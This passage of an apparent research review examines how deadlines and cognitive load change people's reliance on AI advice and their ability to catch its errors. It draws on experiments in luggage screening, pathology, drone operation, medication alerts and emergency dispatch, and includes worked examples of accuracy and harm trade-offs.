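The same two researchers had earlier run a pair of luggage-screening experiments to test whether it matters when advice arrives. People had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each image, and worked alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. In the first experiment, the advice came before the inspection, and people performed worse under the shorter limit whether or not they had an aid. In the second, the advice came after the inspection, and only those who worked alone performed worse under the shorter limit. Advice from an aid can therefore make up for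 a hurried search if the person searches first.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used a slower task to compare showing people an AI's recommendation at the start with showing it after they had given a first answer. Participants chose medicines for sick aliens by applying a list of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short explanation.

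People under time pressure saw two countdowns, one of 60 seconds for each alien and one for the whole session. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers turned red and went negative, but people could keep working. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. In the second, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or with none.

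The table covers the groups that always received advice in the same order. Accuracy includes half marks for choosing the inferior medicine, and over-reliance is the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that people followed.

| Experiment and order | Accuracy without and with timers | Time per alien without and with timers | Over-reliance without and with timers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, advice before | 74%, 72% | 48 s, 39 s | 51%, 56% |
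| First, advice after | 75%, 75% | 65 s, 56 s | 37%, 42% |
| Second, advice before | 77%, 74% | 76 s, 41 s | 41%, 59% |
| Second, advice after | 79%, 76% | 79 s, 55 s | 36%, 44% |

In the second experiment, timers greatly increased over-reliance among people who saw the advice first. The increase in the first experiment was small enough to be due to chance. Swaroop and colleagues found that people who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared, so comparing the same person's timed and untimed work probably hid part of the effect in that experiment. This is also some evidence that a habit learned under pressure carries over to decisions made without it, at least within one session.

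The aid was worth more to people in a hurry. In the second experiment, people without an aid were 66% accurate when they had no timer and 51% accurate when they had one. Seeing the advice first therefore added 11 points of accuracy without timers and 23 points with them, even though people followed more of the bad advice. (In the first experiment, timers made no difference to the accuracy of people without an aid.)

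With timers, giving a first answer before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per alien and reduced over-reliance from 59% to 44%. Since 40% of the recommendations were faulty, people followed about six fewer faulty ones per 100 aliens, or one fewer for every 230 seconds of extra work. Accuracy was only two points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people presumably replaced a faulty recommendation with a wrong answer of their own.

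The benefit may depend on the person. Among participants who received a mixture of formats, Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at those who often followed faulty advice. On hard puzzles with timers, these people were 55% accurate when the advice came first and 70% accurate when it came second. People who seldom followed faulty advice were about as accurate either way, and faster when it came first. This analysis was exploratory, but people's tendency to over-rely was fairly stable, as their behaviour in the first half of the session helped predict their behaviour in the second.

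### What people do with extra time

People tend to stay too close to the first piece of information they receive, which psychologists call anchoring. An AI's answer can act as an anchor, and moving away from it takes time.

In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course, with an AI's prediction on the screen from the start. People had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each student and couldn't move on early. In 8 of the 36 cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction, choosing cases where people should have been able to notice the error. People rejected 48% of these predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25.

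Giving people 15 more seconds per decision raised the catch rate for reversed predictions by 19 percentage points. Over 100 such decisions, people would spend 1,500 more seconds and catch about four more reversed predictions, or one for every six extra minutes. Extra time made little difference in the other 28 cases, where people disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time whatever the time limit. The AI had made seven real mistakes in those cases, and participants apparently didn't know enough to spot them.

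The participants also had a poor idea of the aid's reliability. The researchers had told them it was 85% accurate, as it was in training, but only 58% of its predictions in the main task were right. Someone who believed the 85% figure would reasonably give the AI's answer a lot of weight, especially with only ten seconds to look for a reason to reject it.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, gave participants spatial reasoning and counting tasks and asked for a first answer before showing them an AI's suggestion. Participants with more time to consider the suggestion were more likely to adopt it. More time before the first answer affected reliance differently depending on the task.

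These results fit together if people under pressure stay with whatever came first. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* that the anchor in the student task was the AI's prediction, while in the experiment by Cao and colleagues it was the person's own first answer. A short deadline would then lead to over-reliance when advice comes first and under-reliance when it comes second. Asking people to judge before they see the advice protects them from the AI's mistakes, but if they have no time to reconsider, it also keeps them from using the advice to correct their own.

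### Trauma doctors and pathologists

Most of these participants were novices at the task. Mastrianni and colleagues tested 35 medical providers trained in treating severe injuries, almost all of them doctors. Each provider heard 12 simulated reports on injured patients and had to decide both whether the patient needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed an operation on the brain or skull. The reports lasted a minute and a half on average, and a countdown ended 30 seconds after each report.

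In some cases people had no aid. In others, a display collected the important findings as the speaker mentioned them, and in half of the cases it also gave recommendations once the report ended. The researchers simulated the system and made 75% of the recommendations correct. The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both findings and recommendations as with no aid. The findings alone did not significantly improve decisions, and neither version made people slower.

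People missed the deadline on only 8 of 816 decisions, largely because they didn't wait for all the evidence. They gave about half of their first answers before they had heard any results from the physical examination. On 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on before it appeared. When people saw a recommendation, they seldom changed their minds. They switched to the recommended answer 17 times, and it was right 15 times and wrong twice.

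With so few switches, the recommendations may not have caused much of the improvement. When people settled on an answer while the report was still running, they were right 64% of the time if the display was going to show a recommendation and 55% of the time if it wasn't. The displays were identical up to that point, so the recommendations can't explain this gap. People may have listened differently when they expected a recommendation, or the gap may be due to chance. Mastrianni and colleagues also detected no difference in accuracy between decisions made with correct recommendations and those made with incorrect ones.

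The experiment shows that practitioners can use an aid and still meet a tight deadline. Everyone had the same 30 seconds after each report, so we can't tell from the results what effect the deadline had.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) varied how much time people had. In the study, 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone, then again two weeks later with estimates from a working image-recognition model. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Without the AI, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without a countdown and 15.3 with one. With the AI, the average errors were 11.7 and 12.2 points.

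The countdown also made the experts rely more on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each person moved from their own estimate towards the AI's. If a pathologist's own estimate is 20% and the AI's is 40%, a final answer of 20% gives the AI a weight of 0, and a final answer of 40% gives it a weight of 1. The average weight was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, which would raise this pathologist's final answer from 29.6% to 30.8%. The effect was statistically significant but fairly small.

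This measure counts any change from the first estimate as movement, even a change away from the AI's figure, so part of the weight may reflect ordinary variation between estimates made two weeks apart. But in a separate analysis that accounted for direction, the AI's influence also rose under time pressure, from 0.41 to 0.48, while the influence of the person's own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

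Experts relied more on the AI with the countdown, but they did not reverse more correct judgments. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), the first report on this experiment, used a cut-off of 25% tumour cells, which a sample needs for one kind of DNA test. Experts who had been on the correct side of the cut-off alone ended up on the wrong side with an AI that was also wrong in 19 of 280 judgments (7%) with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

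The 7% is a share of all the judgments made with the AI, not just those where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the experts caught the AI's mistakes. Some experts might also have crossed the cut-off if they had repeated the task without the AI, which nobody did. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, because the answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But the errors varied so much within each group of 19 that a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

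*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024), a third analysis of the same experiment, looked at cases where the expert's own estimate was wrong. The experts followed the AI more closely when it nearly repeated their mistake, but this pattern was weaker under the countdown. When hurried, they seem to have relied on the AI more overall, but less selectively.

### Drone decisions in a few seconds

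Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, studied a much shorter deadline. Seventeen operators watched a virtual-reality view from a drone over a dark landscape and had 2.5 seconds to say whether each object was a target. An aiming mark over the object turned red or blue to show the aid's assessment. One aid responded at once and was right 78% of the time, while the other took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds and was right 90% of the time.

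When the advice was wrong, operators were right 50.2% of the time with the fast aid and 61.1% with the slow one. When the advice was correct, they were right 87.1% of the time with the fast aid and 90.3% with the slow one. There were only two possible answers, so operators who complied blindly would have got almost every case with wrong advice wrong. Operators with the fast aid got about half of these cases right, so Baker and colleagues overstate the response when they call it "blind compliance".

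The slow aid was also more accurate, so the experiment can't separate the effects of speed and accuracy. The delay may be the likelier reason for the higher catch rate, because in the vehicle-selection experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, people with the detailed display caught a smaller share of errors when the aid was more reliable. The delay gave operators about a second to look at the object before seeing the advice. Some may have pressed the button before the advice appeared, which would mean they were ignoring the aid rather than checking it.

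A higher catch rate doesn't mean that people improved more on the aid's accuracy. If we weight the figures for right and wrong advice by each aid's intended reliability, operators were about 79% accurate with the fast aid, slightly better than the aid alone, and about 87% accurate with the slow aid, slightly worse than the aid alone. The slow aid still gave the better result, but only because the 2.5-second limit left enough time for its answer. With a one-second limit, its answer would usually have come too late.

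The paper also reports that simulated teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with misleading advice from the fast aid and 100% with misleading advice from the slow one. The researchers formed these teams by combining answers that people had given separately, using every possible group of eight from the 17 operators. This is a reasonable way to show that people who make the same mistakes can't correct each other by voting. But it doesn't show what operators would do if they could talk, and the sample is still only 17 people, despite the millions of simulated decisions.

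The description of the experiment is also inconsistent. One passage says that visibility was poor throughout and that operators completed three blocks with each aid, while another says that three blocks had a low workload and three a high one. The difference between the aids could therefore partly reflect conditions that the researchers didn't keep constant.

In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 military cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. In scenarios where attacking put civilians at risk and not attacking put allied troops at risk, participants attacked 60% of the time. The researchers report that neither the time limit nor the AI's advice significantly affected how often participants attacked.

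People felt slightly less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from −100 to 100, they rated their responsibility at 70.8 with four seconds and 73.3 with fifteen. The AI's advice had a larger effect, lowering the rating from 75.2 to 69.1. Salatino and colleagues suggest that the lower ratings under time pressure support the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. But they analysed how often people attacked, not how often they followed wrong advice, and someone can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having relied on the AI.

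### Why do the results differ?

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers recorded. The table covers the experiments with published details of how people searched, answered or ran out of time.

| Experiment | Record of checking | Evidence on following wrong advice | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | Area searched and speed | Indirect, through accuracy | Counted as "no weapon" |
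| Swaroop and colleagues, puzzles | Total time only | Direct | Impossible for a single puzzle |
| *Deciding Fast and Slow*, students | Response time only | Direct | Not reported separately |
| Mastrianni and colleagues, trauma | Time of each answer | Direct | Counted separately |
| Rosbach and colleagues, pathology | None | Direct | Not reported separately |
| Baker and colleagues, drone search | Response time only | Direct | Counted as misses |
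| Salatino and colleagues, drone strikes | None | None | Next case began automatically |

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same experiments. Salatino and colleagues cite the luggage experiments with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds as a sign that time pressure may increase over-reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues cite them as evidence that people rely less on an aid when time is short. Overall accuracy doesn't show which interpretation is right, because it falls both when people accept wrong advice and when they reject correct advice.

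The effect of a deadline depends on the task. Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people used an automated aid to assign uninhabited vehicles to missions. They caught fewer of the aid's errors when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. In a similar task with a 25-second limit, people took about 11 seconds on average to decide correctly. A 12-second limit would therefore cut short many of the slower decisions, which probably include many of the careful checks. In the luggage task, by contrast, people still found most weapons when they had five seconds.

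A countdown can also put people under pressure even when it leaves them enough time. In the second puzzle experiment, people who saw the advice first finished in 41 seconds on average, although the recommended time was 60, so they could have spent another 19 seconds checking. The timer for the whole session and the instruction to treat as many aliens as possible may have influenced them more than the timer for each puzzle.

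Relying more on the aid can be a mistake or a sensible choice, depending on how hard the task is and how reliable the aid is. In the luggage task, novices working alone were 88% accurate, slightly better than their aid, so they had little to gain from following it. In the second puzzle experiment, people working alone against the timer were 51% accurate, while the AI scored 70% on the same scale. Following the AI more often was sensible for most people in that experiment, although it also meant accepting more of its mistakes.

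A measure of over-reliance covers only the cases where the advice was wrong, so it can't show this trade-off. Deferring to the aid may still be the best people can do in the time available. *Deciding Fast and Slow* draws on the idea that anchoring can be a reasonable compromise between time and accuracy.

Whether advice comes before or after a person's own answer affects which mistakes they make when hurried. People who see the advice first need time to find a reason to reject it, and people who answer first need time to find a reason to change their minds. This explains why extra time reduced agreement with the AI in the student task and increased it in the experiment by Cao and colleagues. The pathologists also gave their own estimates first, but two weeks earlier. When they returned, the AI's estimate was beside the image, so in practice the advice came first, and the countdown increased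 its influence.

We therefore expect a deadline to increase reliance most when it cuts into the time people need, when their hurried judgments are worse than the aid's, and when they see the advice first. Most of the results fit this, but none of these experiments independently varied deadline length, task difficulty, the aid's reliability and the order of advice. The five-second luggage group is a partial exception, because they saw the advice first and were slightly less accurate than the aid but didn't rely on it more.

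Nearly all of this evidence comes from time limits between 2.5 seconds and two minutes. *Offloading Score* (2026) gives 40 people either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they like, and tests a measure of how much of the work they hand over to the AI. It treats it as established that people rely more on tools under time pressure, and checks whether the measure detects this difference between the two deadlines. Higher scores with the one-hour limit would support the measure only if that assumption is right, and the luggage experiment found no increase in reliance under time pressure.

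## How does cognitive load change the value of an AI aid?

Cognitive load limits how much attention people can give to a check, even when the deadline leaves them enough time. A drone operator with the full 20 seconds to check a radar track may look straight at it without taking in what it shows if someone is talking on the radio and a second video feed needs watching. People under load often gain more from an aid, because they would do worse without it, but they also tend to catch fewer of its errors.

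### Where the load comes from

Some load comes from the main task. A truck half hidden by trees takes more effort to identify than one on an open road, even for an operator with nothing else to do. Competing tasks, such as the radio and the second feed, take attention away from the truck without making it harder to identify. Checking the aid's advice adds load because the operator has to keep the advice in mind, find the evidence and compare the two.

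An AI aid can lighten the main task by suggesting an answer, or it can take over a competing task, such as monitoring a second feed. But the operator must also judge the aid's output, so the total load can rise or fall.

*The impact of AI service quality on researchers’ work wellbeing* uses the term "cognitive verification load" for the effort of checking and correcting AI output, and treats it as a burden that doesn't directly advance the research. That seems fair when a researcher has to look up references that a chatbot may have invented. But a researcher who checks an AI's calculation would probably have checked their own as well, so only the extra checking is a burden added by the AI.

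### Questionnaires, buzzers and brain recordings

The simplest way to measure cognitive load is to ask people afterwards how much effort a task took. Questionnaires are cheap and don't interrupt the work, but they depend on memory and usually give one score for a whole session.

A second task can show how much attention people have left over from the first. In *Real-time prediction of short-timescale fluctuations in cognitive workload*, people monitored and refuelled 3, 5 or 7 uninhabited aircraft, and pressed a foot pedal whenever they felt a buzzer. We would expect them to press the pedal more slowly when they were busier with the aircraft. This method can pick up brief peaks in load that a questionnaire would average away. However, responding to the buzzer also takes attention, so it adds to the load being measured.

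Researchers can also estimate cognitive load with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. As a task gets harder, theta waves (about 4 to 7 cycles a second) usually grow stronger at the front of the head, and alpha waves (about 8 to 12) grow weaker further back. Dividing theta by alpha gives an index of load. If theta rises from 6 to 8 units and alpha falls from 3 to 2, the index doubles from 2 to 4. Tiredness, stress and movement can also affect the signal.

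A low score on any of these measures can mean that the task was easy or that the person skipped the hard part. For example, an operator who accepts every box without looking will find that the work takes little effort.

### A larger gain and twice as many accepted errors

Suppose an aid is right 85% of the time. As in the earlier examples, the numbers are invented, and an operator who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer.

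| | Low load | High load |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's accuracy without the aid | 80% | 65% |
| Wrong advice caught | 60% | 20% |
| Right advice rejected | 5% | 2% |
| Operator's accuracy with the aid | 89.75% | 86.3% |
| Gain from the aid | 9.75 points | 21.3 points |
| Cases where the operator accepts wrong advice | 6% | 12% |

Out of 100 cases, the aid is right in 85 and wrong in 15. Under low load, the operator accepts 95% of the right advice and catches 60% of the wrong advice, which gives 80.75 + 9 = 89.75 correct decisions. Under high load, the operator accepts 98% of the right advice and catches 20% of the wrong advice, which gives 83.3 + 3 = 86.3 correct decisions. The aid is worth more than twice as much to the operator under high load, but the operator also accepts wrong advice in 12 cases instead of 6.

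Although accuracy falls by less than four points, harm can increase substantially. If accepting wrong advice is five times as harmful as rejecting right advice, total harm per 100 cases rises from about 34 units to 62.

The operator's contribution also shrinks. Always following the aid would give 85% accuracy, so the operator adds 4.75 percentage points under low load but only 1.3 under high load. If an operator under high load rejected 4% of correct advice instead of 2%, accuracy would drop to 84.6%, which is worse than always following the aid.

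A busy operator also loses more accuracy if the aid gets worse. If the aid's reliability falls to 70% and the operator's habits stay the same, accuracy drops by about 5 points under low load and 12 under high load.

The fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20% could have two causes. The operator might make the same 20-second check on only a third of the boxes, which would catch about 20% of the wrong advice and reject about 2% of the right advice. Preventing each error would then take about 420 seconds of checking, as it does under low load, and the operator may need help choosing which boxes to check. Or the operator might check every box without concentrating and take in much less. Preventing each error would then take more than 1,500 seconds, and the operator would need fewer competing tasks.

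### Busy operators verify fewer alerts

Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025), in *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance*, studied multitasking in thirty participants who controlled simulated uninhabited aircraft. An AI raised alerts on one of their tasks and gave basic explanations. Each participant worked at low, medium and high workload, and the task with the AI had high priority in some conditions and low priority in others.

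As workload rose, people did worse on the AI-supported task and relied on the AI more, especially when that task had low priority. They also verified fewer of the alerts, even though many were false.

Verifying fewer alerts can be reasonable. Suppose 40 out of 100 alerts are false, verifying an alert takes 5 seconds, and responding to a false one wastes 8 seconds. Verifying them all takes 500 seconds and saves 320, so a busy operator should respond without verifying. If responding to a false alert wastes a minute instead, verifying saves 2,400 seconds and is worthwhile. To judge whether the participants were too trusting, we would need to know how much they lost by responding needlessly.

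Task priority affected how much people used the explanations, but workload had no significant effect. Busy operators may therefore verify fewer alerts without a matching drop in their use of explanations, so a log of opened explanations might not show that verification had fallen. But the experiment had only 30 participants and could have missed a modest effect of workload on the use of explanations.

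These results suggest that if an aid is tested as the operator's only task and then installed to handle a background task, the test will probably overstate the catch rate. Training may help. Alami's 2024 dissertation, *Improving Explainable AI (XAI) Integration in High-Stakes Environments*, found that training reduced blind reliance on an AI's recommendations.

### Eight medicines instead of three

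Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, made the main task larger instead of adding competing tasks. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe medicines for simulated patients. Each patient's list had three or eight medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Students could look up any medicine in a built-in drug reference, and the software recorded what they opened and for how long. Some scenarios had correct alerts, some had none, and in others the system missed the dangerous medicine and raised an alert about a safe one.

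Students who opened the reference seem to have spent about a minute reading it, whether the scenario involved three medicines or eight. Reading took up 33.6% of their task time with three medicines and 19.5% with eight. The median scenario took 165 seconds with three medicines and 325 seconds with eight, so reading took very roughly 55 and 63 seconds, or about 18 and 8 seconds per medicine. These are only estimates, because the median times include scenarios where nobody opened the reference.

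Despite such thin reading, the longer lists didn't make students more prone to errors caused by wrong alerts. Lyell and colleagues call this puzzling, and suggest that even the short lists may have been demanding enough to produce such errors. Another possibility is that students saved time on medicines that looked harmless. With eight medicines on the list, they opened the entry for the dangerous one about as often as with three.

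The alerts had a clearer effect. Students spent 34% of their time reading when they had no alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct. Reading less makes sense when a correct alert has already identified the dangerous medicine. But when the system missed the dangerous medicine, fewer students opened the entry that would have revealed the problem than when they had no alerts.

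Without alerts, 35% of students prescribed the dangerous medicine despite opening the entry they needed, and with wrong alerts, 46% did. Students who avoided errors spent a larger share of their time reading.

In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, Lyell and colleagues found that students who missed the dangerous medicine had a lower cognitive load than those who caught it. They take this as a sign that the students who missed it put less effort into the task. If a hospital only asked its staff how demanding they found the system, it could therefore mistake a lack of checking for a successful reduction in load.

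The students had no deadline or competing tasks, whereas a doctor on a busy ward has both and might not have a minute to read.

### Easy and hard pictures

The cognitive load of a task can vary from person to person. For example, one person may recognise a blurred boat at once while another struggles. In *Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance*, Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues (2024) therefore used EEG to measure each person's load on each decision. Their 34 participants identified objects in 240 pictures with varying amounts of visual noise. For each picture, they had six seconds to choose one of four answers alone, then saw an AI's answer and had six seconds to choose again. The AI was right on 80% of the pictures.

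The researchers calculated the theta-to-alpha index while people answered alone, and used an algorithm to sort each person's decisions into low and high load. For pictures that the researchers had labelled easy or hard in advance, the sorting matched the label 79% of the time.

On low-load decisions, people working alone were slightly more accurate than the AI, and people with the AI were more accurate than either alone. On high-load decisions, people working alone were much less accurate than the AI. The AI's answers helped them, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

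The odds that people resisted wrong advice were also about a tenth as high under high load as under low load. Someone who resisted it 90% of the time under low load, for example, would resist it about 48% of the time under high load. But people were no more likely under high load to adopt correct advice when their own first answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues conclude that on hard decisions people became erratic in judging when to follow the AI, rather than trusting it blindly.

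Part of this drop comes from how the researchers scored the answers. When the AI was wrong, switching to its answer always counted as over-reliance. Keeping a first answer counted as resisting only if that answer was right, and the researchers left out kept answers that were wrong. On hard pictures, more first answers are wrong, so the score falls even if people are no more willing to switch. But halving the share of right first answers would only halve the odds, so the scoring probably doesn't explain the whole tenfold drop.

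A noisy picture takes more effort to judge, but it also gives people less evidence that the AI is wrong, so the recordings don't show that load itself caused the over-reliance. Researchers could separate the two effects by showing everyone the same pictures and giving half the participants a competing task.

In one of the two sessions, a heatmap over each picture showed which parts had influenced the AI's answer. The heatmap made no significant difference at either level of load. Zhang and colleagues point out that a heatmap often highlights a sensible part of the picture even when the AI has misidentified the object, so it does little to help people spot errors.

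### Do explanations reduce the load?

A different kind of heatmap did seem to reduce load for air traffic controllers. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026) tested 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft due to pass too close together. One display showed only the proposed routes. The other used green and red areas to show which route changes would be safe or unsafe, so controllers could see why the algorithm had ruled out the alternatives.

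The EEG index was lower with the coloured areas, by about the same amount for experts and students. This difference was small compared with the differences between people. The type of display accounted for less than 2% of all the variation in the index, but about a fifth of the variation within each person's readings.

In questionnaires, both groups were also more willing to use the system when it showed the coloured areas. But in interviews, the experts ended up favouring the plain display and warned that the coloured areas could clutter the screen and hide important information. Students generally preferred the coloured display. Experience therefore affected people's stated preferences more than it affected how the coloured areas changed their measured load.

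Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could lead to quicker decisions and fewer errors, but they didn't measure speed, accuracy or errors. The lower EEG readings could mean that controllers understood the advice more easily, or that they examined it less closely. We can't know which from this experiment, because it didn't test whether controllers would notice a bad route.

More information can also add to the load. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, a randomised trial, supports a simple display of the AI's advice over a histogram of its uncertainty, which may have overloaded the pharmacists. Verifying a medicine is fairly simple, and pharmacists often do it alongside other duties. A histogram takes some work to interpret, while a controller can see at a glance whether a route runs through a red area.

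### An AI that withholds advice

Another way to reduce the load of judging advice is to give less of it. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested this in an online experiment with 455 participants, who made eight personal finance decisions, first alone and then with an AI's advice. The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it withheld advice on two of the first six decisions. The instructions said that the AI gave advice when its input would be beneficial, but the researchers had chosen the two decisions at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

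The effect depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The researchers called the 115 people with the highest ratings "experts", though they may have had no professional experience.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts" who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden reported by "experts" (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
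| Mental burden reported by others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

People who thought they knew about finance reported about 20% less burden when the AI sometimes withheld advice. People with less confidence in their knowledge reported no reduction, perhaps because they still had to make the decision but had less help. Their slightly lower acceptance could be due to chance.

Wolczynski and colleagues argue that the "experts" accepted more advice because their burden was lighter, but they estimate that this accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points. Participants also rated the burden after making all their decisions, so those who found the advice easy to accept may have remembered the task as less tiring.

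The comparison may also exaggerate the relief. When one group received no advice, the other received a recommendation for an equally good alternative, even if the person had already chosen well. Needless contradiction is probably more tiring than most advice. The researchers found no sign that people who experienced more disagreement accepted less advice later, but the disagreement may still have affected the burden.

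The AI's advice was always sound, so accepting more of it could not make decisions worse. With a fallible aid, withholding advice could improve decisions as well as reduce load. Suppose the aid in the worked example is right on only 10 of a particular set of 20 cases. A busy operator who sees its advice gets 11.8 of them right on average. Without the advice, an operator with the usual 65% accuracy gets 13 right and has nothing to verify. But these cases may also be hard for people, and if the operator alone would get fewer than 59% of them right, showing the advice still improves accuracy.

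### What people say about load and checking

Survey evidence also links higher cognitive load with less checking. Alhur and Alnasser (2026), in *Modeling Behavioral Determinants of Following and Verifying AI-Generated Health Advice*, surveyed 487 adults in Saudi Arabia who had used AI for health questions. People who reported a higher load were less inclined to verify the advice and more inclined to follow it unverified. For each standard deviation of extra load, the intention to verify was 0.27 standard deviations lower, after accounting for people's skill with online health information and confidence with technology. The link was weaker among people more confident with technology.

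Alhur and Alnasser write that cognitive load reduced verification, but they measured both in a single survey, so they can't show which came first. People who never intended to verify may have paid little attention to the advice and so found it confusing. The survey measured intentions to verify rather than actual checks, and fewer than a third of the respondents had looked for health information from AI in the previous three months. The researchers recruited respondents through social media and mailing lists, and most were men with university degrees.

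In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months, with 21 to 36 people each time. In the last survey, 74% said they used AI for difficult problems, compared with 57% for simple ones and 48% for complex ones. People were also less confident that they could prove an answer correct when the problem was harder. This suggests that they turn to AI for some of the problems where they are least able to check its answers. But AI use didn't simply rise with difficulty, since fewer people said they used it for complex problems than for simple ones.

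The researchers also gave participants four mathematics problems and report that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest to 47.8% on the hardest. The first three percentages are consistent with a group of 21 people and the last with a group of 23, so the decline may be partly due to differences in who was tested. The study had no group without AI, so the results don't show whether AI made people better or worse at checking.

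The table shows which findings rest on people's own reports.

| Study | Source of load | Measure of load | Evidence on checking or reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alami and colleagues | Competing tasks | Set by the researchers | Recorded behaviour |
| Lyell and colleagues | Longer medicine lists | Set by the researchers | Recorded reading and errors |
| Zhang and colleagues | Hard pictures | EEG | Recorded answers |
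| Cartocci and colleagues | Understanding proposed routes | EEG | None |
| Wolczynski and colleagues | Judging advice | Self-reported | Recorded acceptance |
| Alhur and Alnasser | Understanding health advice | Self-reported | Self-reported intentions |
| Hümmer and colleagues | Harder problems | Self-reported difficulty | Self-reported confidence, recorded answers |

### When does judging the advice use up the saving?

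An aid reduces the operator's work if reading and checking its advice takes less effort than making the decision alone. Suppose an unaided decision takes 60 seconds of full attention, reading the advice takes 5 and checking it takes 20. With the aid from the worked example, an operator under low load rejects about 13% of the advice and then has to decide from scratch, which adds an average of 8 seconds per decision. The total is 33 seconds, a saving of 27. If the check took more than 47 seconds, the aid would increase the operator's work, though it might still make the decisions more accurate.

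The saving is therefore largest when an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. This may be why the controllers interviewed by Cartocci and colleagues saw less use for AI in simple conflicts between two aircraft than in conflicts between several. An experienced controller can resolve a simple conflict almost immediately, so judging the algorithm's route could take longer than choosing one. The "experts" in the finance experiment may also have seen less use for advice on decisions they had already made.

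Alerts can create work. Suppose an operator spends one minute an hour looking for aircraft that are about to enter restricted airspace. If an AI raises ten alerts an hour and each takes 15 seconds to judge, the operator spends two and a half minutes on the same task. The extra time may be worthwhile if the AI finds aircraft the operator would have missed, but the AI doesn't reduce the operator's load.

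An aid can also save effort on average and still overload people when they are busiest. Suppose advice arrives once a minute and takes 20 seconds to check, while the operator's other work takes 20 seconds in a quiet minute and 50 in a busy one. Each busy minute then contains 70 seconds of work, even though the average is only 55 if half the minutes are busy. The operator will skip or rush checks in those busy minutes, and if busy scenes are also harder for the AI, more of its advice will be wrong then.

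## What happens in medicine, aviation and military operations?

Outside the laboratory, the time available for a check ranges from a few seconds in a cockpit to several years for a building on a target list. An emergency dispatcher can't put off checking an alert, because the caller may be with someone whose heart has stopped. The quality of the evidence also varies. Doctors have run randomised trials and accident investigators have cockpit recordings, but most of what the public knows about military strikes comes from officials talking to reporters.

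### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested an AI alert on live emergency calls in Copenhagen between September 2018 and December 2019. The software analyzed each call and estimated every second how likely the patient was to be in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's screen or recorded the alert without showing it.

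Dispatchers could ignore an alert, or accept it and immediately send an ambulance and a doctor. The software did not explain its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out, so a dispatcher who wanted to check one had to question the caller. The results cover the calls in which the patient really was in cardiac arrest.

| | Alert on screen | Alert hidden |
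|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests that the dispatcher recognised | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Average time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

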